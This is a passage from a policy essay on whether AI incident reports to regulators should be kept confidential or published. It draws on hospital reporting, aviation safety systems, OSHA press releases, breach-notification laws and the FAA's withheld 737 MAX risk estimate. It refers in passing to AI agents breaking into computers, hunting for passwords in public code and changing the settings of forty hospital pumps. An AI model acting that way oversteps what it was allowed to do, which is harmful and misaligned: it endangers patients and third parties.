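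Pennsylvania receives hundreds of thousands of reports a year and Minnesota receives hundreds, though Pennsylvania has only a little over twice as many people. Differences in what the two states require could account for nearly all of this gap, so it is weak evidence that confidentiality increases reporting. Minnesota requires reports of roughly thirty kinds of grave events, such as operating on the wrong part of the body. Pennsylvania also requires reports of incidents that harmed nobody, which are far more common.

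Older counts have the same problem. Connecticut received almost 15,000 reports in 1996, 14,000 of them from nursing homes, according to the Institute of Medicine. Colorado's program received 17 reports in its first two years and more than 1,000 ten years later. Colorado was one of the two disclosure states in Weissman's survey, so reporting can increase greatly even in a state that discloses some information to the public. States also differ in how often they inspect hospitals and whether they penalize them for failing to report.

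A better test, which none of these studies ran, would follow one state through a change in its publicity rule while its list of reportable events stayed the same, and would review medical records from before and after the change to count what hospitals should have reported.

### Why pilots report

Aviation is the usual example of confidentiality working. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, accepts voluntary reports from individuals such as pilots and air traffic controllers about events that affected, or could have affected, flight safety. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ran the system at first, but pilots were reluctant to report to their regulator, so NASA took over while the FAA kept paying for it. By the late 1990s, the system was receiving over 30,000 reports a year on a budget of about $2 million.

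NASA does not accept anonymous reports, because its analysts may need to ask the reporter questions. After any follow-up, they remove the identifying details and keep the report in a database that anyone can search online. NASA also sends safety alerts, sometimes after a single report, and publishes a monthly bulletin.

The FAA also offers limited immunity. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a fine or a license suspension, although the FAA can still record the violation. The policy does not cover accidents, crimes, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years.

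This doesn't show that secrecy leads people to report more. NASA hides reporters' identities but publishes much of what they report, whereas SB 53 exempts the whole report from public-records requests. The immunity also gives pilots a personal reason to file. A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude, and suspects that a controller noticed, can protect her license by reporting it. We can't tell how many of the 30,000 reports come from trust in NASA and how many from the wish for protection. We also can't calculate a reporting rate, since nobody knows how many reportable incidents occurred.

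The system's independence also limits what it can achieve. NASA does not recommend particular solutions, because it wants to remain an "honest broker" between pilots and regulators. By 1999 it had warned for 23 years about confusion over call signs, the names that identify aircraft over the radio, and nobody had found a permanent fix. Because NASA removed identifying details from reports, airlines also could not find the ones about their own flights. In 1997 the FAA began testing a program in which employees report to both their airline and the FAA, with the pilot and flight identified, and a joint committee decides what to correct.

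When an accident kills somebody or substantially damages an aircraft, however, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and publishes its findings. American aviation therefore already has something like the division that the Institute of Medicine wanted for hospitals. This does not guarantee that the public hears of a regulator's own estimate of danger, as the Boeing 737 MAX case showed.

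### From nurses and pilots to AI companies

Most of this evidence is about individuals deciding whether to fill in a form. But the EU, California and New York require companies to report, and only a handful of companies build the most advanced models.

De-identification would protect those companies much less than it protects pilots, because an unnamed pilot who misheard a call sign could be any one of thousands.

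Companies also respond to incentives differently than individuals do. A tired nurse may skip a report because she assumes a colleague has filed it. A company with a legal department will weigh the harm it expects from reporting against the penalty for silence and the chance of being caught. Publication increases that harm, but legislators can also raise the penalty. A publication rule would therefore probably deter more reports in California than in the EU, where the maximum fines are much larger.

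People often fail to report an event because they have not recognized it, and this is probably the finding that carries over best to AI incidents. A promise of confidentiality could not have made Anthropic report its agents' intrusions sooner, because the company had not yet looked in its logs.

The executives' worry about internal reporting also seems relevant, because an engineer who sees an agent behaving strangely is in much the same position as a nurse who notices a wrong dose. If she expects her account to appear in the newspapers, she may write less, or her manager may ask her to call a lawyer before writing anything. A rule that published only the company's statement to the authority, and kept engineers' internal notes private, would reduce this problem, though the engineer would still know that her notes could contribute to a published statement.

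The Institute of Medicine's argument for publicity does not fully apply to AI incidents. The Institute could treat serious harm as hard to conceal because a hospital death leaves a body, a family and a medical record. The victim of an AI agent's break-in may notice nothing, and even the agents' public messages on the German wiki stayed out of the news for months.

### A model with invented numbers

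Nobody has measured how much publicity reduces reporting by AI companies, but we can work out how large the reduction would need to be to justify confidentiality. Suppose 100 reportable incidents occur in a year. Under a confidential rule, companies report 80 to the authority, and 5 of those reports later become public. Under a public rule, companies report only 50, and all 50 become public. Suppose also, for now, that outsiders discover no incidents on their own.

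| | Confidential rule | Public rule |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents the authority learns of | 80 | 50 |
| Incidents the public learns of | 5 | 50 |
| Incidents nobody outside the company learns of | 20 | 50 |

The authority learns of 30 more incidents under the confidential rule, and the public learns of 45 more under the public rule. Rival developers, foreign governments and the owners of the affected computers learn only what the public learns, unless the authority chooses to tell them more. If the authority warned rivals about all 80 incidents, they would also learn of more incidents under the confidential rule.

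More generally, let *c* be the share of incidents that companies report under the confidential rule, *p* the share they report under the public rule, and *s* the share of confidential reports that later become public. The authority learns more under confidentiality whenever *c* is greater than *p*. The public learns more under confidentiality only if *s* × *c* is greater than *p*, so *s* must exceed *p* ÷ *c*. With these numbers, the authority would have to publish more than 62.5% of the reports it receives, but it publishes 6.25%. If it kept publishing five incidents a year, the public would learn more under confidentiality only if the public rule produced fewer than five reports a year.

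Which rule is better depends on what the authority and the public do with the information. Let *A* be the value of the authority learning of an incident, and *B* the additional value of the public learning of it too. The confidential rule is worth 80*A* + 5*B*, and the public rule is worth 50*A* + 50*B*. The confidential rule is better if 30*A* is greater than 45*B*, which means *A* must be more than one and a half times *B*. Someone who trusts the authority to investigate and warn people will accept that more easily than someone who expects it to file the reports and do nothing.

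Discoveries by outsiders need not change this comparison much. Suppose that journalists and researchers uncover a fifth of the incidents that would otherwise stay hidden from the public, whichever rule applies, and that the authority reads the news. The authority then knows of 84 incidents under the confidential rule and 60 under the public rule, and the public knows of 24 and 60 respectively. Both gaps between the rules shrink by a fifth, so the value of *A* at which the two rules are equal is still one and a half times *B*. In practice, outsiders will find some kinds of incident much more easily than others. If they mostly find those that companies would have reported under either rule, their discoveries will do little to make up for the 30 reports lost under the public rule.

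It also matters which 30 reports disappear. Suppose that 10 of the 100 incidents cause serious harm, and that companies report all 10 under either rule because they expect somebody to notice. Under the public rule, the authority would then lose only reports of lesser incidents. Legislators could follow the Institute of Medicine and publish the 10 serious cases while keeping the other 70 reports confidential. The authority would still learn of 80 incidents, and the public would learn of at least the 10 serious ones. This arrangement fails if publicity makes companies hide serious incidents or describe them as minor to keep them confidential. Unlike hospitals, AI companies might often be able to do either.

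The hospital studies suggest that the model should also account for how many incidents companies notice, because confidentiality affects only whether they report the incidents they have noticed. Suppose companies notice 40 of the 100 incidents, and report 80% of those under the confidential rule and 50% under the public rule. The authority then receives 32 reports under the confidential rule and 20 under the public rule, so the advantage of confidentiality falls from 30 reports to 12. If legislators also required companies to search their test logs, and this raised the number of incidents noticed to 80, the public rule would produce 40 reports. That is more than the 32 the authority would receive under the confidential rule without searches, and the public would learn of all 40.

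## What does publication achieve that a confidential report cannot?

The comparison between a confidential rule and a public one depended on *B*, the value added when the public learns of an incident that the authority already knows about. Publication could add that value by deterring other companies, warning people who can protect themselves, or getting politicians to act. Researchers have studied all three effects outside AI, and the evidence for deterrence is by far the strongest.

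### Deterring other companies

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces and fines employers that break its safety rules. In May 2009 its headquarters told regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to fines of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The releases named the employer, described the violations and went to local newspapers and the trade press. David Michaels, who headed OSHA from 2009 to 2017, called this "regulation by shaming".

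Publicized employers had worse safety records than others, so simply comparing the two groups would reveal little about the effect of publicity. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) avoided this problem by using the cutoff for press releases. An employer that OSHA fined $41,000 is much like one that it fined $39,000, but only the first was due a press release. OSHA had not announced the cutoff, so employers could not aim for a fine just below it, and Johnson found no sign that fines clustered on either side. He then examined later inspection results at other nearby workplaces in the same sector, where managers and workers were most likely to have seen the news.

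The regional offices followed the rule loosely. In Johnson's 2017 draft, going over the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. Inspectors later found about 0.45 fewer violations at workplaces within 5 kilometers of an employer just over the cutoff. Since the rule had produced a press release for only about a quarter of those employers, the effect of an actual release must be about four times as large, or roughly 1.7 fewer violations, a 73% reduction from the comparison workplaces' average of 2.36. The reduction appeared immediately and lasted for the three years Johnson followed. Workplaces in other sectors did not improve.

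Johnson's best-known estimate is that one press release deters as many violations as 210 inspections. He explained the calculation in Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'* (2020). In the three years after a press release, OSHA carries out about 311 inspections in the same industry within 50 kilometers of the workplace it names, and those inspections find about 30% fewer violations. An earlier study had found that an ordinary inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 48%. A press release therefore has about 30/48 of the effect of an inspection at each of the 311 workplaces, which comes to about 194 inspections with these rounded figures. The 2017 draft counted only workplaces within 5 kilometers and arrived at "at least 40".

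Johnson also found about 0.13 fewer serious accidents per area over three years near employers just over the cutoff, compared with an average of about 0.28. The effect is too large to take literally because, if only a quarter of those employers had a press release as a result of the rule, each release would have prevented about half an accident, which is more than the average area had. The result is decent evidence that accidents fell, but not of how much.

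Edwin Foulke, who headed OSHA from 2006 to 2008, told Safety+Health that too many variables affect injuries to credit a press release with reducing them. Johnson's design addresses most of this objection, because the other variables would have to change abruptly at the cutoff, and he found no effect when he tried false cutoffs. Foulke's doubt that the effect lasts is harder to dismiss, because Johnson's data follow workplaces for only three years and the Trump administration ended the policy.

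OSHA had also inspected and fined the employers just below the cutoff in this study, and their inspection records were public on the agency's website, where Johnson downloaded them. The publicized employers differed mainly in that someone had told the newspapers about them. In a 2022 talk, Johnson added that the effect was larger where local newspapers were strong. If California merely repealed SB 53's public-records exemption and released reports only when a journalist asked for one, it might get little of this deterrence.

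The second feature is that OSHA publicized what its own inspectors had found, so an employer could not avoid the press release by keeping quiet. The AI laws rely on companies to report themselves, so a press release about each report would embarrass only the companies that obeyed the law, and might also discourage reporting. Publicity about penalties for failing to report, or about the findings of an investigation like the California attorney general's, would be closer to what Johnson studied.

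It is also uncertain whether AI developers would respond for the same reasons. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that workplaces improved only where unions were strong. Johnson attributes this to employers' fear of what their workers would do with the news. Employers do not seem to have been trying to predict what inspectors would look for next, because violations of the rules named in a press release fell no more than other violations.

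The workers in Johnson's study were worried about their own safety, whereas an AI agent that breaks into a hospital supplier endangers strangers. Engineers who can build the most advanced models are scarce enough to have bargaining power without a union, but it is unclear how many would use it on behalf of a company they have never heard of. On the other hand, the leading developers are few and follow each other's news closely. Anthropic searched its test logs because of what had happened at Hugging Face. That is one company looking for old incidents rather than preventing new ones, but it is the kind of reaction among peers that Johnson measured. Some deterrence should carry over, though the figure of 210 inspections comes from American workplaces and can't be used to estimate the size of the effect on AI companies.

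### Warning the people at risk

Every US state requires companies to tell people when somebody may have stolen their personal data. A person who receives a notice can check her bank statements or ask a credit agency to block new accounts in her name. If the notices work, identity theft should fall after a state starts requiring them.

In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used identity-theft data from the US Federal Trade Commission. States passed their disclosure laws in different years, so they could compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

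The estimate changed between drafts. In *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier described an early version, with data up to 2007, that estimated the reduction at only 2%. Adam Shostack's *Please read more carefully* quoted a 2008 draft that found no statistically significant effect. Shostack objected to a headline that presented the draft as proof that the laws don't work, and he was right that failing to detect an effect doesn't show there is none. But an effect that appears in some drafts and not in others is probably small.

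Even if the letters are useful, their measured effect is likely to be small. According to Romanosky and colleagues, corporate breaches caused at most 35% of identity thefts with a known cause, and a letter about a breach can't prevent the rest. The data might also understate the benefit, because people told to watch their accounts may be more likely to notice and report a theft.

*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) still describes the effectiveness of breach notification laws as "far from settled". Kesari, in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, objects to treating them as a single policy. Some require companies to notify regulators as well as consumers, some let individuals sue, and they differ on how likely harm must be before a company has to send a letter. An average effect across all of them may not describe any one law well. The Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification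 Laws* (2016) adds that organizations with weak security may not detect a breach at all, in which case they have nothing to disclose. Similarly, AI developers cannot disclose incidents recorded in test logs they have not searched.

The 6.1% estimate for the breach laws also combines two effects. The letters warn consumers, and the prospect of having to send them gives companies a reason to spend more on security to protect their reputation and sales. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* treats this incentive as the main way the laws are supposed to work. The effect of the warnings alone may therefore be smaller than 6.1%.

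This evidence is also difficult to use in favor of publication because a company sends a breach letter to the people whose data it lost, not to the public. A confidential reporting law could likewise require the Oakland company to tell the pump supplier without telling anybody else. Publication adds to this only when nobody can list the people at risk.

The Oakland case shows how that can happen. If agents of this type search public code for passwords, everyone who has left a password in public code is at risk, and no company or agency knows who they all are. Only a public notice can reach them. Such a notice could also be more useful to its readers than a breach letter. The supplier can replace a password in a few minutes, which makes the stolen one useless, while a consumer who receives a breach letter cannot easily replace her Social Security number or date of birth. But a notice helps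 only if somebody reads it, so it would have done little for a dormant wiki that nobody was looking after.

Public warnings should therefore help against AI agents when a large, unknown group of people can make a quick fix. When the victims are known, a private message would work as well and reach them sooner.

### Getting politicians to act

Legislators face more problems than they have time to address. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that they usually learn of a problem through indicators, such as statistics, or through feedback on existing programs, but that this is often not enough to get their attention. The problem then needs a push, which may come from a "focusing event" such as a crisis or disaster.

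Kingdon's definition was loose, and Thomas Birkland tightened it in 1997 so that researchers could measure it. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, a paper that Birkland co-wrote, set out his conditions. A potential focusing event

- is sudden;
- is relatively rare;
- does harm, or reveals the possibility of future harm;
- does or threatens harm that is concentrated on a particular place or community of interest; and
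- becomes known to policymakers and the public "virtually simultaneously".

The word "potential" matters, because Birkland doubted that anyone could tell in advance how much attention an event would attract.

The forty-pump incident could satisfy the first four conditions. The agent changed the settings without warning, such events are rare as far as anyone knows, and they reveal a danger to hospital patients, who are a definable group. Birkland's third condition is broader than the AI laws' definitions in that it includes events that only suggest future harm.

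If the company reports the incident confidentially, the fifth condition fails by definition, because an official at Cal OES knows about the pumps but the public doesn't. Even if forty patients had died, the public wouldn't know if the report was the only way to find out. The legislators who could change the law might not know either.

Publication can lead the public and officials to recognize a problem at nearly the same time. DeLeo and colleagues call this moment "alarmed discovery," a phrase they borrow from the economist Anthony Downs. Officials then have to respond while people are watching. If a confidential report reaches them months earlier, they can decide in private that the problem is minor, and nobody will ask them to explain why.

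A confidential report could still lead to a new law. Officials who read the reports may draft one themselves, and DeLeo and colleagues note that indicators that pile up quickly can put a problem on the agenda much as a disaster does. The contents of a report may also come out later. If a journalist discovered in 2028 that Cal OES had known about the pumps for a year, the public and most legislators would find out at the same time, and the discovery might become a focusing event. But the argument would then probably be about who had hidden what, and legislators might spend more time on Cal OES than on stray passwords.

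Even fully public disasters often fail to change policy. *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift?* (Glaus, Gavilano and Ingold, 2024) identified 13 major floods in Switzerland between 1848 and 2020 and concluded that three, in 1868, 1987 and 2005, had led to fundamental changes in flood policy. Those three did the most economic damage. Newspaper coverage was not decisive, since the 1987 flood received little. It mattered more that groups who wanted a change were already active when the flood came.

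Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, compared the natural disasters that 85 countries suffered with how each government rated its own progress on disaster policy over the following years. Countries with more frequent or more severe disasters generally did not report more improvement. Governments may be poor judges of their own progress, but that seems unlikely to hide a strong effect completely.

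Attention to mass shootings in the United States does not reliably lead to stricter gun laws. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) found that state legislators introduced 15% more gun bills in the year after a mass shooting, and more still when the media covered it heavily. The shootings had no significant effect on the number of laws that tightened restrictions. In states with Republican-controlled legislatures, the number of laws that loosened restrictions doubled.

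DeLeo and colleagues credit the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill with ending a long deadlock in Congress and producing the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. But they also cite research indicating that single events tend not to lead to change, and that experience has to accumulate first. That research is a reason to publish more than the one or two most dramatic AI incidents.

These studies show that public knowledge of a disaster is far from sufficient for policy change. They can't show how much secrecy reduces the chance of change, because none of them compares public disasters with hidden ones, and a flood would be hard to hide. The Swiss result doesn't help much with that question either, because people whose houses are flooded know about it even when newspapers barely cover it.

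Publicity about AI incidents will probably put them on legislators' agendas. Newsom's September order to reconsider SB 53's reporting duty followed incidents that the law didn't cover but the public had heard about. It is much more doubtful that the resulting laws will make AI safer. That will depend on who is in power and what proposals they have ready.

### What publication can cost

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing the death rates of individual hospitals and surgeons after heart-bypass operations. The states adjusted the rates for how sick the patients were, but only using what was in the records. A surgeon who could see that a patient was frailer than her records showed could improve his published score by declining to operate. In one survey, 63% of cardiac surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates for the operation because of these report cards.

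*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared the two states with the rest of the country from 1987 to 1994. It covered all elderly heart-attack patients as well as those who had surgery, because a report card can change who gets an operation but has little effect on who has a heart attack. After publication, surgeons operated more often and shifted towards healthier patients. Costs rose, and outcomes worsened, particularly for sicker patients. Earlier studies had found dramatic improvements in New York, but they counted only patients who had surgery, so some of the improvement may reflect surgeons turning sicker patients away.

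The report cards had a benefit too. According to *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, a larger share of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for them. Dranove and colleagues still concluded that the report cards had left patients worse off, at least in the short run.

For an AI company, the equivalent of a risky patient is a demanding safety test. If newspapers ranked developers by their number of incidents, the developer that ran the hardest escape tests and searched its logs most thoroughly might come last. The easiest way to improve its rank would be to test less. An authority would struggle to correct for this, because the company knows best how hard its tests are. Public notices about single events are less of a problem than a ranking, though a journalist could add them up. Publishing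 the number of tests next to the number of incidents would help, as would requiring some tests by law.

Publicity can also cause alarm out of proportion to the harm. Poliquin, Luca and Malhotra counted 940 deaths in public mass shootings between 1989 and 2014, or 0.1% of all US firearm deaths, while suicides made up 55%. Yet Quartz's *Harvard researchers uncover what happens with US gun laws after mass shootings* reported that each mass-shooting death had about 66 times as much effect on the number of gun bills as an individual gun murder.

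It is harder to say how much alarm is proportionate for AI. SB 53 is mostly concerned with catastrophes that have not happened, so the number of people AI agents have hurt so far is a poor measure of how worried legislators should be. News reports could describe the forty pumps as a narrowly avoided massacre or as a clerical error, and neither description would be obviously wrong. Publicity might still distract legislators from less dramatic problems, such as fraud that people commit with ordinary chatbots, which may do more damage each year without producing a sudden event.

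Publication can also help attackers. An account of how the agent got into the pump supplier would carry that risk, while an OSHA press release about a missing guardrail does not. How much the account would help criminals depends on how many already knew the method and how quickly the owners of the passwords act.

Most of the benefits of publication don't require explaining how the agent got in. To deter other companies, an authority has to name the developer and describe what it did wrong, and to get legislators' attention it has to say what happened and who was in danger. Warning suppliers is harder, because they can't protect themselves unless they know what to fix, and advice to replace any password that has appeared in public code also gives an attacker a good idea of where to start. The authority would have to judge whether suppliers are likely to act on the notice before criminals do.

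## What happened when the FAA kept its 737 MAX risk estimate to itself?

A regulator that is free to choose whether to warn the public can choose badly. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that a flaw in Boeing's 737 MAX airliner would cause about 15 more fatal crashes if nobody fixed it. The FAA did not publish the estimate, and a second MAX crashed 97 days after the estimate was made.

### From the first crash to the hearing

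On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had software called MCAS, which pushes the nose down when a sensor indicates that the plane is climbing too steeply. The sensor was faulty, and MCAS activated more than 20 times while the pilots fought it. Most MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS, because the FAA had agreed to Boeing's request to leave it out of their manual.

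On November 7 the FAA issued a public emergency directive. It warned that a bad sensor reading could push the nose down repeatedly, with "possible impact with terrain", and told pilots to use an existing procedure. It did not mention MCAS or Lion Air. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, the FAA had deleted a reference to MCAS from its draft. Stephen Dickson, who took over the agency in 2019, said an unfamiliar name might have confused pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, replied that the directive had not given pilots an adequate understanding of the system they might have to counteract.

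The name soon became public after airlines pressed Boeing for information. Boeing described MCAS to them on November 10, and newspapers were reporting on it within two days. At a meeting on November 27, an official of the American Airlines pilots' union complained to Boeing that the Lion Air crew "didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane".

The FAA finished its risk assessment on December 3 and presented it to a review board in its Seattle office on December 11. Few people outside that office seem to have seen it. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, later said it had stayed inside the FAA and Boeing. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with its details. On February 14, 2019, Bahrami briefed DeFazio and another committee member on the Lion Air crash, which the FAA described to them as a "one-off". The FAA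 has refused to say who in its leadership knew of the estimate.

On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing everyone on board. By March 12, authorities in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Singapore and several other countries had grounded the MAX. That evening the FAA said it had no basis for doing the same, and that no other authority had given it data that would justify action. If DeFazio was right about who had seen the estimate, those authorities lacked relevant data that the FAA had. The FAA grounded the plane on March 13, after satellite data and wreckage linked the two crashes.

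The public learned of the estimate in stages. The Wall Street Journal reported some aspects of it in July 2019, according to *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*, a later Journal story reposted by ProgramBusiness. The House Transportation Committee released the assessment itself at a hearing on December 11, 2019, a year and eight days after the FAA completed it. The hearing transcript, *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), records that some of the documents were marked "Export Controlled". DeFazio said the FAA apparently put that stamp on everything, and the committee agreed to disclose the documents on the grounds that withholding them was contrary to the national interest.

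### How the FAA arrived at 15 crashes

The FAA used a standard method, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology. In outline, the analyst multiplies the number of aircraft by the time each will fly, the chance of the fault per flight hour, and the share of crews that will fail to handle it.

The FAA assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years each, or 144,000 aircraft-years, and that one pilot in 100 would respond wrongly to a false MCAS activation. The Columbian gives the result as 15.4 crashes. Dividing that by the 1% failure rate gives about 1,540 false activations, or one every 94 aircraft-years. If each jet flew 3,000 hours a year, a plausible figure but not the FAA's, there would be one false activation in about 280,000 flight hours and one crash in about 28 million. DeFazio said that the flaw did not meet the FAA's criterion of "10 to the minus 9", or one in a billion.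 On these numbers, the crash rate was about 36 times that limit.

The committee reported more than 2,900 expected deaths, or about 188 per crash. This total includes the five deaths on the ground that the FAA added for every 100 people killed on board.

The committee's report translates the result into one fatal crash every two years for 30 years, which treats all 4,800 jets as if they were already flying. Good Morning America put the fleet's life at about 45 years. Both figures could be right if each jet flies for 30 years and Boeing delivers them over 15 years. Either way, the risk would have started low, since only 387 jets were in service when the Ethiopian plane crashed.

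The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019, so the chance of a crash before then is a more useful figure. If an average of 400 jets flew for the seven months after the assessment, they would have flown 233 aircraft-years in total. At the FAA's estimated crash rate, that gives 0.025 expected crashes, or about a 1 in 40 chance of one.

That figure depends heavily on the assumption about pilots:

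| Share of crews that respond wrongly | Crashes over the fleet's life | Expected crashes in the seven months before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (the FAA's assumption) | 15.4 | 0.025 |
| 10% | 154 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 770 | 1.25 |

The FAA had little basis for choosing the first row. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian that the method "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative". For a different assessment, he had asked several FAA pilots how likely crews were to mishandle a failure, and their answers varied hugely. Boeing had some evidence about MCAS. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation and called the result catastrophic. Boeing told the committee that it could find no record of sharing this with the FAA.

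The service record also suggests that the 1% was the weak point. By March 2019 the fleet had flown very roughly 300 aircraft-years, so the FAA's assumptions imply about three false activations. Three are known. Two led to the crashes, and the third happened on the Lion Air jet the day before it crashed, when an extra pilot in the cockpit reportedly helped the crew recover. Three events are too few to measure a rate, and two of them involved the same faulty sensor. Still, the FAA seems to have been about right on how often the fault would occur but badly wrong on how pilots would cope.

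The best argument that publishing the estimate in December 2018 would have helped is probably that airline pilots could have told the FAA its 1% figure was too low. Their union was already arguing with Boeing about MCAS. The figure of 15 crashes might also have frightened passengers.

### The FAA's defense

Dickson told the committee that the agency had believed its emergency directive would suffice until Boeing fixed the software, Aerospace America reported. He conceded that the assessment showed an unacceptable level of risk, but according to Good Morning America, its purpose was to set a timeline for the fix. The FAA also said such assessments are one of several safety tools it uses regularly, according to FlightGlobal.

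The timing supports the last point. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe a procedure in which the FAA acts at once if a danger looks urgent and carries out the full analysis later. The FAA issued its directive 26 days before the assessment, as that procedure allows. An agency that regularly makes such estimates can't be expected to announce each one publicly.

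The appeal to the directive is much weaker. The committee's report says the FAA predicted more than 15 crashes even with the directive in force, and the 1% of pilots it expected to fail would already have received its instructions. The directive can't rebut the estimate, because the estimate measured the danger that would remain with the directive in place.

A better defense of the FAA is that a fix was coming. Regulators often let aircraft fly while a manufacturer works on a repair, and a 1 in 40 chance of a crash before July sounds less reckless than 15 crashes. But few passengers would call that risk small, and neither they nor the airlines could weigh it, because nobody had told them about it.

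Another argument for secrecy, which the FAA does not seem to have made, is that an engineer who expects her estimate to appear in the newspapers may choose assumptions that make the risk look smaller. No one could have proved a pilot assumption of either 1% or 10% wrong, so it would have been easy to adjust.

### What the investigators found

The House Transportation Committee's majority staff wrote the final report, which blamed the crashes partly on "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", according to the committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). On the risk estimate, the report mainly criticized the FAA for letting the plane keep flying. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX jets between the two crashes, and each added to the risk. The committee also found that the FAA knew MCAS was a primary cause of the Lion Air crash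 when it made the estimate, contrary to Dickson's initial testimony.

Republican members were less critical of the FAA. AJOT reported that two of them, in a statement on an earlier timeline by the Transportation Department's inspector general, said the agency had followed its certification process and relied on assumptions that it now had to re-examine.

A 2021 report by the Department of Transportation's inspector general lends some support to both sides. It found that weaknesses in certification had hindered the FAA's oversight of the MAX. FAA engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the Lion Air crash, and an internal review of it was still with managers when the Ethiopian plane crashed, according to The Columbian. The FAA was therefore still learning how the system worked when it made its December estimate.

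In 2023 the inspector general examined the risk assessments and found that the FAA had followed its process after the crashes, HSToday reported. But that process was flawed. The FAA had not updated the underlying order and guidance in over a decade, and it lacked "quantifiable human factors data, such as pilot reactions to non-normal situations", according to a Reuters story by David Shepardson. With that data, the FAA could have judged whether 1% was reasonable.

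The same report describes how, in the three days after the second crash, FAA engineers recommended grounding the plane while senior officials waited for better data. *Flying* described this as ignoring the agency's own engineers. *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* quotes a passage more favorable to the officials, which says that the first raw data lacked enough detail to compare with the Lion Air flight and that some early information suggested MCAS might not be involved. FAA officials also told the inspector general they were frustrated that foreign authorities had grounded the plane before anyone had data linking the crashes. Those authorities turned out to be right, although they may have been acting more on caution than on evidence.

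The FAA accepted all seven of the inspector general's recommendations. A review that Congress ordered from the National Academies had already found in 2022 that the public could not easily see how the method worked, according to Flying. Outsiders would therefore have struggled to check the estimate even if the FAA had published the number alone.

### The Washington collision

Sometimes an authority has the information but nobody draws a conclusion from it. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter collided with a passenger jet about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft.

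The National Transportation Safety Board found that between October 2021 and December 2024, helicopters and commercial planes near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times, or about 13 times a day. In 85 of those cases they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had this data before the collision. The helicopter route also left as little as 75 feet of vertical separation from planes landing on one of the runways, which anyone could have worked out by comparing the charts.

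In January 2026 the board concluded that the FAA had helped cause the accident by placing the route so close to the approach path, failing to review its helicopter routes and the available data regularly, and failing to act on recommendations to reduce the risk. The board also faulted controllers for relying too much on pilots to see and avoid each other, and the helicopter crew for not keeping clear of the jet.

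Secrecy explains less here than in the MAX case. NASA's public database already contained pilots' reports of close calls with helicopters at the airport, but nobody had added them up. Publishing a total might still have had an effect that the scattered reports did not. The FAA permanently restricted helicopter flights near the airport within days of the board announcing its figures in March 2025. But the deaths of 67 people presumably influenced that decision more than the figures did, so it is only weak evidence that the same total would have led the FAA to act a year earlier.

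### Must an authority warn anyone about an AI danger?

The FAA could have published its conclusion and still protected Boeing's data, because most of the inputs to the estimate were not Boeing's secrets. The fleet size and service life were ordinary planning figures, and the share of pilots expected to fail was the FAA's guess. The sensor's failure rate might have come from confidential company data, and a reader who knew the other inputs could work it out from an exact estimate, as in the arithmetic above. The FAA could have prevented this by saying only that it expected more than a dozen crashes over the fleet's life unless Boeing changed the software.

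Regulators could also publish risk estimates for AI. The Cal OES analyst who has reports from three developers of agents searching for passwords could publish an estimate that such agents will break into a hospital supplier about twice a year until the developers change how they train them.

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires the office that receives the reports to warn suppliers, hospitals or other developers.

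The EU comes closest to a duty to warn, at least for high-risk systems. Its general market surveillance law, Regulation 2019/1020, requires authorities to publish any information they consider relevant to protecting end users. Because the authority decides what is relevant, an EU equivalent of the FAA could have concluded in good faith that pilots needed only the directive.

That regulation governs products, and the AI Act places no similar duty on the AI Office when it receives a report under Article 55, which sets the only reporting duty that currently applies. Article 78 preserves existing obligations to warn but creates no new ones.

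If legislators did want such a duty, the MAX case suggests that they should word it carefully. The FAA warned the public in its directive of November 7, which described the hazard and told pilots what to do. That would probably have satisfied a law requiring an authority to "warn of serious dangers". But the directive didn't say how likely another crash was, which the FAA did not estimate until December. A useful duty would therefore cover the authority's judgment of how likely the event is to happen again, and require a new notice when that judgment changes. Officials could give the likelihood in words or as a range, since the method isn't precise enough to justify a figure like 15.4.

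Such a duty would not have helped in Washington, where nobody at the FAA had drawn a conclusion from the data. Legislators would also have to require the authority to analyze the reports it receives and record its conclusions. Otherwise Cal OES could receive a hundred accurate reports of AI agents searching for passwords and, if nobody analyzed them together, have nothing to warn anyone about.

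## Can delayed, anonymized or aggregated publication combine the two?

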